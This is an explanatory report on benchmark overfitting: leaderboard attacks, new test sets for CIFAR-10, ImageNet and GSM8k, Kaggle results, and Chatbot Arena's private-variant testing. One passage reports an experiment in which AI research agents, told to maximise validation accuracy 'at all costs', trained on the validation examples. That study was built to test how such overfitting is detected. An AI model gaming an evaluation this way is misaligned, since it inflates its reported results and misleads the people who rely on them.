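Allouah and Duchi tested whether the weakness matters on real data by adapting the majority-vote attack to stored results from four benchmarks. These were HELM Capabilities and HELM Lite, two test suites from Stanford; LiveBench, which regularly replaces its questions to limit contamination; and the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models whose weights anyone can download.

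They divided each benchmark's questions into three parts, one for choosing two models, one for the leaderboard and one for checking the result. They chose two existing models with different strengths. Each submission was a router, a random rule for sending each question to one of the two models. Both models' answers were already recorded, so scoring thousands of routers didn't require running a language model.

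They compared two kinds of feedback. With scalar feedback, the leaderboard published a router's average score only if it set a new record. With Pareto feedback, it published a router's scores on all tasks unless an earlier submission was at least as good on every task and better on one. After submitting the last random router, the attacker combined the promising ones into a final router by majority vote.

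The attack used 2,048 submissions for LiveBench and 32,768 for each of the others. Allouah and Duchi repeated it 250 times, and in each trial they recorded the largest gap between the published best score and the best score on the held-out questions. The table gives the 90th percentile of these gaps, so one trial in ten had a larger gap. A false winner is a final router that ranked first among the original models on the leaderboard questions but not on the held-out ones.

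| Benchmark | Score gap, Pareto | Score gap, scalar | False winners, Pareto | False winners, scalar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 6.4 points | 3.9 points | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 10.5 points | 7.2 points | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 4.6 points | 2.0 points | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 11.9 points | 3.5 points | 100% | 61.2% |

Across the four benchmarks, the gap averaged 8.4 points with Pareto feedback and 4.1 with scalar feedback. The final router ranked first on the leaderboard in 95% of trials with Pareto feedback and 49% with scalar feedback, but it never ranked first on the held-out questions.

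Some of each gap would exist without an attack, because both sets of questions are limited samples and one may happen to be harder. The comparison between the two kinds of feedback is more reliable, since the attacker submitted the same routers in the same order under both. Pareto feedback did more damage on all four benchmarks. The difference is clearest on HELM Lite, where there were almost no false winners under scalar feedback, but almost all winners were false under Pareto feedback.

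The scalar leaderboard in these attacks was weaker than Blum and Hardt's Ladder because it published any new record, however small the improvement. When Allouah and Duchi required an improvement of more than half a point on HELM Capabilities, the share of false winners fell from 56.0% to 8.4% with scalar feedback, but only from 93.2% to 66.8% with Pareto feedback. Larger margins reduced the share further, but they can also hide real improvements and make the published scores less accurate.

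The attacks show that real benchmarks have this weakness, but not that developers have been exploiting it. Few organisers would accept 32,768 submissions from one team, and developers do not normally build systems by choosing at random between two models. Allouah and Duchi do not determine how often the problem arises in ordinary development. They suggest that finding out would require tracing which comparisons guide the design of later models and checking whether the resulting gains persist on new data.

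## New test sets for old benchmarks: how much overfitting was found

Attacks on leaderboards show only how badly designers could overfit a test set. To measure how much they usually overfit, researchers have to find new examples that resemble the old ones but played no part in any model's design, then score existing models on both. If a model does worse on the new examples, either its old score was too high or the new examples are harder, and it is often difficult to tell which.

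### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

By 2018, researchers had been competing on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for almost ten years. That year, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and found that a broad range of neural networks lost 4 to 10 percentage points of accuracy on them (*Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, 2018). Their next paper, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), reported results for both benchmarks.

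Recht and colleagues followed the original procedures as closely as they could. CIFAR-10's creators had taken its pictures from a larger collection called Tiny Images and paid students to label them. Recht and colleagues took 2,000 new pictures from the same collection, matched the keywords within each class, and had two team members label them. For ImageNet, they searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for pictures uploaded at about the same time as the originals. They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to pick out the pictures that showed the right object. They compared the new ImageNet test set of 10,000 pictures with the official validation set of 50,000, which most researchers had used as their test set.

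The table shows some of the results.

| Benchmark | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet-28-10 | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
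| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

Every model did worse on the new pictures. Recht and colleagues estimated that the drop on ImageNet was equivalent to about five years of progress. But the order of the models hardly changed, and a straight line predicted the new accuracy from the old one very well:

CIFAR-10: new = 1.69 × old − 72.7

ImageNet: new = 1.11 × old − 20.2

According to the first formula, a rise from 90% to 95% on the old CIFAR-10 test goes with a rise of about 8.5 points on the new one.

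### Reuse or harder pictures?

Recht and colleagues divided the drop into three parts. The first is sampling error, which is at most about 1 point for 10,000 pictures, far too small to explain the drop. The second is the adaptivity gap, the amount by which adaptive reuse of the old test set has inflated the old score. The third is the distribution gap, the effect of any difference between the kinds of picture in the two tests.

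If test-set reuse were the main cause, later models should have larger drops, because their designers had more old scores to learn from. Each point gained on the old test would then bring less than a point on the new one, and the slope of the line would be below 1. Both slopes were above 1, so Recht and colleagues attributed the drops mainly to the distribution gap.

The slope for CIFAR-10 is less impressive than it looks, because a model that scores 98% can lose only a few points even when its error rate rises sharply. PyramidNet's error rate almost tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while that of random features did not quite double, from 14.4% to 26.9%. The better model therefore lost fewer percentage points of accuracy, but its error rate grew by a larger factor.

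Recht and colleagues found that a different scale fitted the data better. It assumes that each picture has a difficulty, each model has a skill, and the difficulties follow a bell curve, so each accuracy can be converted to a number of standard deviations, with 84% at 1 and 97.7% at 2. On this scale PyramidNet and random features both fell by 0.45 and Wide ResNet by 0.47, as one would expect if the new pictures were harder by the same amount for every model. The apparent advantage of later models disappears, but there is still no sign that their designers had overfitted more.

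Recht and colleagues made three versions of the new ImageNet test to see how much the choice of pictures mattered. At least ten workers had judged each candidate picture, and its selection frequency was the share who said it showed the object. The pictures in the original test had an average selection frequency of 0.71.

| Pictures in the new test | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
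|---|---|---|
| Frequencies matched to the original pictures | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Any with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten with the highest frequency in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three versions came from the same source and had correct labels, yet average accuracy varied by 14 points across them, so a distribution gap is a plausible cause of the original drop. It does not fully explain the drop, because the matched pictures had a slightly higher selection frequency than the originals and should have been a little easier. Noise is one possible reason. When only about ten people judge a picture, some hard pictures get a high frequency by luck, and raw search results probably contain more hard pictures than ImageNet's finished set.

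Recht and colleagues also could not rule out that reuse had inflated every model's score by about the same amount, which would leave the order and the slope unchanged. To test this, they would have needed images drawn at random from the same pool as the old test set and kept hidden for years. They knew of no such set for either benchmark.

### Kaggle's private scores

Kaggle usually splits a competition's test set at random into a public part and a private part. Contestants submit answers for both parts without knowing which examples are in which. When the split is random, both parts come from the same distribution, so any difference between a submission's two scores comes from reuse of the public part or from chance.

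Roelofs and colleagues examined 120 competitions that had each received at least 1,000 submissions, looking most closely at the 34 scored by plain accuracy. In all but one of the 34, submissions scored about the same on the private examples as on the public ones, so improvements on the public examples carried over to the private ones. One of these competitions had 35,247 submissions, but its public part had about 249,000 examples, so chance could have raised a score only slightly.

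Overfitting should be worst among the leading entries, so Roelofs and colleagues repeated the comparison for the top 10% of submissions. In a contest to predict which insurance policies customers would buy, public accuracy was now about 1 percentage point higher than private accuracy, with both around 55%. In a speech recognition contest, private accuracy was higher by a similar amount.

They also tested whether chance could explain the differences. For each submission, they calculated how often randomly redividing the same right and wrong answers would give a difference at least as large. Large differences were more common than expected by chance, especially among the top submissions and least among each team's first entry. Overfitting would produce this pattern, but with 200,000 test examples even a tiny systematic difference is statistically significant, and a random division tends to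 affect similar submissions in the same way. These contests probably had some overfitting, which usually changed accuracy by less than a percentage point.

The three clear exceptions had unusual test sets. In a contest on recognising surfaces from a robot's sensors, the organisers confirmed that the split between public and private test data was not properly random. In another, about 4,000 brain recordings came from only seven people, so the test set was effectively much smaller than it looked. The third had only 90 public examples. For a model that is right 80% of the time, a score on 90 examples has a standard deviation of 4.2 percentage points, so a contestant who tries many variants can easily find one that scores well by chance.

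Roelofs and colleagues' result is better evidence than the ImageNet study that reuse itself does little harm, because harder examples cannot explain it. But it covers a shorter period, since contests end, whereas researchers may reuse a permanent benchmark for a decade and copy whatever scored well.

### A fresh copy of a school arithmetic test

Researchers competing on ImageNet mostly trained their models on a fixed set of images that excluded the test images, so the test set could influence the models only through their scores. A language model's training data may contain the test questions, so a new test set can reveal this contamination as well as overfitting from adaptive reuse of the old test.

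*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a new version of GSM8k, the set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. GSM1k has 1,205 problems, all written by people without help from a language model. Each writer saw three GSM8k problems and had to write new ones that took a given number of steps to solve. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded it if the answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed all the checks. The team then removed some more so that the answers would be about as large as those in GSM8k.

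Zhang and colleagues took more care than Recht's team to check that the new test, GSM1k, was not harder than the old one, GSM8k. They showed people four problems from GSM8k and one from GSM1k and asked them to find the odd one out. People picked correctly 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8k and 4.36 from GSM1k. Two language models trained only on data from before 2021, which could not have included GSM8k, did about equally well on both tests.

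Some newer models scored up to about 8 points lower on the new problems in GSM1k than on GSM8k, far more than sampling error can explain. Nearly all versions of Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models did better on GSM8k. The leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Gemini and Claude, showed little or no drop, and the Claude models did slightly better on GSM1k. If GSM1k had simply been harder, all the models should have lost points.

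The drop could come from contamination, or from a developer overfitting GSM8k by choosing settings according to its scores. To look for contamination, Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the exact text of the GSM8k test problems. Models with larger drops tended to assign the text a higher probability, with a squared rank correlation of 0.36. Training on the problems would raise this probability, but choosing settings by score normally would not. The correlation is therefore good evidence of contamination across the whole group of models, but weak evidence about any one of them, because training on many similar problems can also raise the probability.

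An overfitted model could still be useful. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on the new problems than on GSM8k, but it still solved more than half of them, about as many as a model 25 times its size.

The leading models' scores may have dropped only slightly because their developers filtered the training data more carefully, or because the models were good enough at arithmetic to solve new problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. Zhang and colleagues favoured the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop and the company is unlikely to have filtered the data for that model alone. If they are right, a contaminated model can also show a small drop, because contamination no longer makes much difference to its score.

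To prevent overfitting to GSM1k, the team withheld it but promised to publish it by June 2025, or earlier if three open models of separate origin reached 95% on it. By June 2024, the best models scored above 95% on GSM8k, so neither test can now distinguish the leading models. Repeating the comparison for current models requires a new test set modeled on a harder benchmark.

### Why reuse did so little harm

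The results of the image and Kaggle studies were hard for theorists to explain, because adaptive reuse can in principle ruin a test set quickly. One possible explanation is Blum and Hardt's suggestion that researchers behave as if they were using the Ladder. Other researchers have looked for explanations in the models, the test questions and the way people describe a method.

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared the 66 ImageNet models that Recht's team had tested. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the pictures. If their mistakes had been independent, the figure would have been 62%. When two models make the same mistakes, a test set that happens to be easy for one is also easy for the other, so picking the one with the better score gains less from luck.

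Two models that are each right on 75.6% of pictures, the average for the 66 models, would disagree on about 37% of them if their mistakes were independent. If they disagree on only 15%, the random part of the difference between their scores is about a third smaller, which only partly explains the puzzle.

Mania and colleagues' guarantees support a similar conclusion. With 50,000 pictures, the ordinary union bound allows about 257,000 models, fixed in advance, while keeping every score within 1 point of the truth with 95% confidence. Accounting for similarity raises that number about fourfold. For a fixed number of models, this would narrow the margin by only about 4%, because the margin grows with the square root of the logarithm of that number. If one also assumes that some pictures are easy for every model and that mistakes on the rest are independent, the number of models allowed rises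 to about 100 million. But when designers choose models after seeing earlier scores, the number of possible models multiplies. Two exact scores on 50,000 pictures can already lead to 2.5 billion different models. Similarity can be the full explanation only if real designers would build very few of these.

Tests with more possible answers can also be harder to overfit. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, proved that in the worst case an attacker needs at least about m times as many scores to overfit a test with m classes as to overfit a yes/no test by the same amount. This holds as long as the number of scores is small compared with the number of examples divided by m. *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (2019) later settled how much overfitting is possible for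 any number of classes.

Random guessing on 50,000 yes/no questions produces scores with a standard deviation of 0.22 percentage points. With 1,000 classes instead of two, the standard deviation is 0.014 points because almost every guess is wrong, so an attacker can gain much less from lucky guesses.

Attackers can start from a good model instead of guessing. On ImageNet, Feldman and colleagues' most successful attack took an existing model's two most likely answers for each picture and tried only to choose between them. After 5,000 scores, this raised accuracy by about 3 points. The simple majority-vote attack would gain about 10 points on a yes/no test of the same size. ImageNet's 1,000 classes therefore gave it some protection, and ordinary researchers are unlikely to carry out such an attack by accident. But the number of classes cannot explain why other benchmarks showed little overfitting.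 CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, and researchers have since found little overfitting on yes/no tasks as well.

Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, proposed a more general explanation based on the length of a model's description. They imagine an expert who knew the field thoroughly when the test set was created but has been asleep since. The description must tell this expert enough to rebuild the model. The shorter it is, the less information from the test set the model can contain.

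The reason is again the union bound. A message of b bits can describe at most 2^b models, however many scores the designer saw before writing it. With n test examples, the score of every such model is within

√((b · ln 2 + ln(2/0.05)) / 2n)

of its true value with 95% confidence. For 100 bits and 50,000 examples, this is 2.7 points. If one instead counts every sequence of scores that a designer might have seen in 1,000 tests, the margin is about 33 points.

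The argument is attractive because published methods are often a short list of familiar choices. But nobody can consult the sleeping expert, so someone has to judge how much such a person would need to be told. That judgement is easier to test now that AI agents can rebuild the methods.

### Testing the idea with AI research agents

In June 2026, Bertran and colleagues reported experiments with three agents, all copies of Claude Opus. The first, the explorer, tried to build the best model it could for a task. It wrote training code, received a score on a validation set that it could not see, and decided what to try next. A second agent read the explorer's record and summarised the method in a few dozen tokens (words or word fragments). A third, the reproducer, received the summary and the training data but no validation scores or code from the explorer.

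The eight tasks ranged from predicting incomes from census data to classifying pictures and training small language models, and two required only yes/no answers. For each task, Bertran and colleagues kept a separate holdout that no agent could use. The explorers' validation and holdout results stayed close on all eight tasks, even after as many as several hundred attempts.

Whenever an explorer set a new record, Bertran and colleagues had a reproducer try to match it from a summary of at most 32 tokens. The reproducer came within 5% of the explorer's result, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases. The three failures were on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, where the summary left out necessary details. With an empty summary, reproducers did only about as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the summaries carried useful information.

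In one case, an explorer had made about 30 unusual choices while training a language model. Bertran and colleagues gave each summary of its method to five reproducers. A 16-token summary, including the network's size and the optimiser (the rule for adjusting its parameters), was enough to match the result. The 8-token summary omitted the batch size (the number of examples the model processes at a time) and two other settings, and performance fell sharply.

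These experiments support the short-description idea, but the formal guarantee for a 32-token summary is weak. With 100,000 possible tokens and 5,000 validation examples, the margin is about 20 points. The bound treats all 32-token strings, including nonsense, as equally likely, whereas real summaries are far more predictable. The bound also covers only the reproducer's model, not the explorer's.

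Bertran and colleagues got tighter guarantees by limiting the feedback the explorer received. In a second set of runs, the explorer saw only whether each model beat the previous best, and it did as well as or slightly better than explorers that saw exact scores. Each run allowed at most 50 attempts and seven records. The first attempt always sets a record, so there are about 14 million ways to place the other six among the remaining 49 attempts. With 5,000 examples, this still gives a margin of only 4.7 points, and a more exact calculation roughly halves that margin where accuracy is high. The actual differences between validation and holdout results ranged from 0 to 1.9 points.

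They then tried to make the method fail. They told explorers to maximise validation accuracy "at all costs" and gave them the validation examples. For several tasks they also used a smaller validation set or added wrong labels, which made memorising more rewarding. Many explorers trained on the validation examples. At 38 of the 102 records, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result.

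Reproducers with 128-token summaries could not match these inflated results. Bertran and colleagues flagged a case as overfitted whenever the reproducer fell more than 5% short of the explorer. This rule caught all 38 overfitted cases (100% sensitivity) and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64 (91% specificity).

This separation is impressive, but the test was easy. The explorers had trained on the validation examples, which the reproducers did not have, so the reproducers could hardly have matched them. The experiment does not show whether the alarm would detect the subtler overfitting that comes from reacting to scores. False alarms would also matter more in ordinary use. If 50 of 1,000 results were overfitted and the error rates stayed the same, the alarm would flag all 50, but also about 90 that were not overfitted.

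Unlike Arora and Zhang's sleeping expert, Claude was trained on years of papers about what works on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and some of that knowledge came from researchers who reused those test sets. A few tokens may therefore be enough partly because the reproducer's training already included the results of earlier overfitting. The holdout could not reveal this, because Bertran and colleagues made it by randomly dividing each benchmark's standard evaluation data. If the whole field had fitted its methods to the CIFAR-10 test pictures, both parts would give scores that were too high. The experiments are good evidence about the agents' own search, but much weaker evidence about the decade of research before it. Bertran and colleagues recommend repeating them on data collected after the model's training ended.

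### Do rankings survive?

Moritz Hardt, who worked on several of these studies, concludes from them that benchmarks are useful mainly for ranking models. Accuracy often changes from one dataset to another, even a similar one, but the order of the models tends to stay the same. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", because researchers ignored the statistical rules for using test sets and made progress anyway. He explains that progress by the stability of model rankings. The essay shares its title with his book about why benchmarks work, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025).

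*ImageNot* (2024) provides the most striking evidence for this view. It built a dataset as large as ImageNet but otherwise as different as possible. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, it chose pictures from a noisy collection of web pages by comparing the surrounding captions, without people checking them. It then trained the main network designs of the ImageNet era from scratch on the new data. They ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, and each improved on its predecessors by about as much.

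Because the networks were trained from scratch, this experiment tests their designs, not the trained models. It can check for the method overfitting Falkenauer complained about because its problems were constructed differently from the benchmark. If designers had fitted their networks to the quirks of ImageNet, some of the later designs should have lost their lead. The evidence covers only a few well-known designs for image classification, and *ImageNot* warns against extending it to other uses of benchmarks, such as measuring what a model can do.

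The claim also holds better for a long list of models than for the top of a leaderboard. On Recht's new ImageNet pictures, the model in first place fell to third, and the one in fourth rose to first. Both scored 72.2% to one decimal place, so the test could not reliably separate them. AlexNet predictably stayed far below models that beat it by 25 points, but companies compete over much smaller differences, for which the old order is not a reliable guide.

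Hardt himself doubts that rankings of language models are as stable, because some models have had more practice at the test task than others. GSM1k shows how this could distort a ranking. If two models both score 75% on GSM8k, but one loses 8 points on new problems and the other loses none, they are not equally good at such problems. Hardt too recommends training every model on the task before comparing them, but an outside tester may lack the permission or computing power to train other companies' models.

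Combining many tasks into one ranking causes a further problem, apart from the difficulty of protecting a hidden test when users weigh the tasks differently. Hardt points out that adding weak models to some popular benchmarks can change the order of the strongest ones, for instance if the overall ranking depends on how many rivals a model beats on each task. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (October 2026) describes him as believing that AI benchmarks are "fundamentally broken" but can be fixed.

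In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo accepts that a benchmark can be a good guide for research but objects that many decisions need accurate scores and not only a ranking, since the top-ranked model may still be too unreliable for the job. A researcher misled by a test loses some time and can try again, but if a regulator wrongly decides that a system is safe enough to release, other people suffer the consequences.

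Koyejo also argues that even the ranking needs separate evidence for each benchmark. In Recht's study, the models kept their order when tested on somewhat harder pictures. The study did not test contamination, unequal preparation, or a benchmark so easy that all the leading models score close to 100%. According to Koyejo, close to half of widely used benchmarks can no longer separate the leading models, so they have no meaningful ranking to preserve.

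## Chatbot Arena and the choice of the best of many private variants

Asking new questions every day can keep a benchmark from leaking or becoming too easy. Chatbot Arena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched in May 2023, gets its questions from the public. A visitor types a request, two anonymous language models answer it, and the visitor votes for one of the answers or declares a tie. The site later changed its name to LMArena and then to Arena, and became a company. By June 2026 its paid evaluation service had annualized revenue of $100 million, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026).

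### From votes to scores

A simple count of wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that people also use to rank players in sports. It gives every language model a score R, and the chance that a voter prefers model A to model B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

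A program finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. A model 20 points ahead of another should win about 53% of their contests, and one 100 points ahead should win about 64%. The formula can also compare two models that were never paired, as long as a chain of shared opponents connects them.

A score based on few votes is imprecise. For closely matched models, the standard error is roughly 347/√n points after n votes, or about 10 points after 1,200 votes and 5 after 4,800.

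### What new questions protect against

LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* explains that Arena's founders wanted live questions because language models train on most of the public internet. A developer cannot train a model on a question that nobody has asked yet. The protection is incomplete because people repeat questions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that 7.3% of the requests in its sample from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025.

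Voters' preferences also change more slowly than their questions. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) notes in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that bulleted lists and answers of a certain length tend to do better. A developer who tunes a model to write this way will therefore win votes on new questions too.

New questions also don't prevent selective reporting. A developer who enters many variants of a model and publishes only the best score is likely to publish a lucky one. Langford's "overfitting by review" describes the same effect when reviewers select the paper with the best result, but here a single company both produces all the candidates and selects among them.

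### Finding the private variants

Arena lets developers test unreleased models under codenames. It gives the results only to the developer, who can then decide which variant to release. Singh and colleagues investigated this practice as part of a larger study that drew on about 2 million battles (contests between two models) and covered 243 models from 42 providers. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. The team began the study because one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in too few battles.

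Arena's published data leave out the private tests, so between January and March 2025 Singh and colleagues used a program to start 5,864 battles and ask the anonymous models who they were. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon, and found none from university laboratories. Meta's 27 were all from the weeks before it released its Llama 4 models. It had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images.

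A model's statement about its origin is weak evidence. Some of LMArena's own experimental systems, for example, identified themselves as Google or OpenAI models. But 20 of the 27 variants attributed to Meta named Meta or Llama at least eight times each, and LMArena did not dispute the count in its reply. The other seven had similar codenames and named Meta or Llama between one and four times each.

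### How much the best of 27 gains

Suppose 27 variants are equally good and each score has a standard error of 10 points. The highest of 27 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score will on average be about 20 points too high. A rival model that is truly 15 points better but enters only once would finish behind the top-scoring variant about two times in three.

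Real variants differ in quality, so choosing the one with the highest score also brings a real improvement. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and the standard error is still 10, the measured scores have a standard deviation of √(20² + 10²), or about 22 points. The winner will then score about 45 points above the average variant, with about 36 of those points due to better quality and 9 due to luck.

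In a simulation by Singh and colleagues that combines the two effects, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points, which implies that the variants' scores had a standard deviation of about 27. A summary in the same paper gives a gain of about 100 points from only ten variants, which would require a standard deviation of about 65. The size of the effect therefore depends heavily on how much the variants are assumed to differ.

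In March 2025 they also tried private testing on the real Arena, entering two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, each with a margin of error of about 20 points, and four other models ranked between them. Chance alone often produces a gap like this, and a developer who can see both scores can publish the higher one.

Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. This gap is about 2.2 times its standard error, so the versions may really have differed in quality. But Singh and colleagues describe these scores as the extremes of what they observed, which makes the gap weaker evidence of a real difference.

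### LMArena's reply on private testing

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena denied favouring large companies. It said that any provider could submit as many public and private variants as LMArena had capacity for, and that larger laboratories submitted more because they developed more models. It also said that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, and that in 2025 it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI.

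This partly answers the charge of favouritism. Singh and colleagues inferred favouritism mainly from which providers used private testing, and LMArena's explanation would produce the same pattern. But providers could test several variants only if they knew this was allowed, and Cohere learned that others were doing so only in discussions with LMArena that began in November 2024. LMArena also promised that a future policy would explicitly allow every provider to do this, which suggests that the existing policy was unclear.

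Letting every developer submit the same number of private variants would not make the scores accurate either, because the inflation grows with the number each developer submits. A university group that can afford to build only one model would not benefit from permission to submit 27.

LMArena next objected that the scores of the identical copies lay within each other's confidence intervals and so were no evidence of a difference in performance. This is correct, but it does not answer the charge of selection, because picking the highest score inflates the result even when the scores differ only by chance. If 27 variants are equally good, the 95% confidence interval of the highest-scoring one lies entirely above the true value about half the time.

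LMArena was also right that Singh and colleagues chose the spread in their simulation arbitrarily. LMArena put the true effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The bell-curve calculation gives about 14 points for 50 equally good variants, so that figure is plausible. The two sides disagree partly because LMArena counted only luck, while the simulation also included real differences between variants.

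LMArena considers those real gains a benefit, since a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, it said that if testing helps models "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". Whether this is fitting or overfitting, as Whiteson and colleagues use the terms, depends on the target distribution. A variant that wins more votes is better for Arena's users, but their questions are not typical of how people use language models overall. For example, one set of 33,000 Arena conversations included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer.

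### Would fresh votes correct an inflated score?

LMArena argued that the selection bias disappears as new votes arrive. This is true of the part that comes from luck, because the new votes did not influence which variant the developer chose. How quickly it disappears depends on whether the old votes still count.

Suppose each of 27 equally good variants receives 2,000 votes before release. The top scorer's rating will be about 16 points too high. If Arena keeps the old votes, another 2,000 will reduce this bias to about 8 points, and reducing it to 2 will take about 14,000 new votes in total. If Arena discards the old votes at release, the bias disappears at once, but the score is less precise until enough new votes arrive. Arena has shown that it can recalculate a score this way. On 12 July 2026, it updated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards to include only votes from 1 July onwards,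 without giving a reason in its changelog.

Readers cannot learn from fresh votes how many variants a developer tried. Willison wanted a footnote beside the top model giving this number and the scores of the unreleased variants. Readers could then distinguish a family of models that all score well from a single model that scored well by luck.

### Who gets the data

Developers get data as well as scores from private variants. A company that runs its own models can keep every request Arena sends to them, but a company whose models run on another company's servers could ask for only 20% of the data involving its models. When Cohere went from one variant to three, the share of requests it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

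Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7%. LMArena objected that the true share of open models was 40.9%, not about 9%. The 9% covers only fully open-source models, and adding the open-weight ones brings the total to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

LMArena acknowledged that it showed the best models more often to improve its users' experience. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of battles, while the highest figure for a model from the start-up Reka was 3.3%. Showing their models more often gives the leading companies more data for training their next models, although it may be a sensible way to run a popular website.

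Singh and colleagues estimated how much this material helps by training three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model with different amounts of Arena data. They compared each version with Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult requests from Arena, and used GPT-4o to pick the better answers. They also tested the versions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Arena data in the training mixture | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
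|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, a relative gain of 112% according to the paper. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has no human voters, so the experiment does not show such a gain on Arena itself. The objection is fair because, although model rankings on ArenaHard closely match Arena's, with a correlation of 98.6%, the match may not hold for models trained specifically on Arena data.

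Singh and colleagues interpret the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the gain was specific to Arena, but training on open-ended requests could make a model more helpful in all kinds of conversation without improving its multiple-choice answers. Testing the three versions on conversations from people who do not use Arena would help settle this.

### Models that stopped appearing

Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although LMArena's code listed only 47 as retired. Among proprietary models, 80% were retired or inactive, compared with 87.8% of open-weight models and 89% of fully open-source models.

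Retiring old models is unavoidable, but it can distort the scores if voters' questions change. Between April 2023 and January 2025, the share of requests in English fell from over 80% to nearly 50%. A model that was unusually good at Russian but was retired in 2023 would keep a score based mostly on English requests. Its former opponents' scores would also be distorted, because Bradley–Terry scores are calculated as if a model's strength were the same in every battle.

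In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, removing one model halfway through changed the final ranking. The simulated models had very uneven abilities. One had a 90% chance of beating another on the first task but only a 20% chance on the second. The simulation therefore shows that removing models can change a ranking, but not how much it changed Arena's. LMArena accepted the complaint about secrecy and has kept a public list of retired models since June 2025.

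### The Llama 4 model that Meta did not release

Llama 4 had caused a separate dispute a few weeks before Singh and colleagues published their study. According to the later conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the provider that tested 27 variants then listed one model publicly on the leaderboard, where it ranked second. But that model, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was not the one that Meta offered for download.

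In a statement that Willison (2025) quoted on 8 April, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It added that Meta's interpretation of the policy did not match what LMArena expected from providers. LMArena released more than 2,000 battle results for the public to examine and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard.

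Even a perfectly accurate score would have misled people here, because it was for an experimental version and not the model that people can use. Testing the available model would have fixed this, whereas collecting more votes for the experimental version would not.

LMArena first replied to Singh and colleagues that it published scores only for models that providers released. The Llama 4 listing had not met that standard. Willison pointed out that the reply also did not address selection, since a company can test dozens of models and release the one with the highest score.

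### What Arena has changed

According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, in July 2025 LMArena gave less weight to battles between models that appeared often, and tightened its limits on how many votes it counts for the same popular request. In September 2025 it began marking the scores of models it had tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until enough fresh votes arrived.

This label applies to any model tested anonymously, whereas the one LMArena promised in its reply applied only if a provider had tested more than ten models in parallel. But LMArena had also promised to wait for 2,000 fresh votes, and the current policy requires only "enough" votes.

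The current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, also addresses the Llama 4 problem. Before Arena publishes a score for a model that isn't yet available elsewhere, the developer must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. If they turn out to differ, Arena removes the model. The April 2026 version, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, already had this rule. It also let providers choose a system prompt (standing instructions for the model), but the current policy doesn't mention this option.

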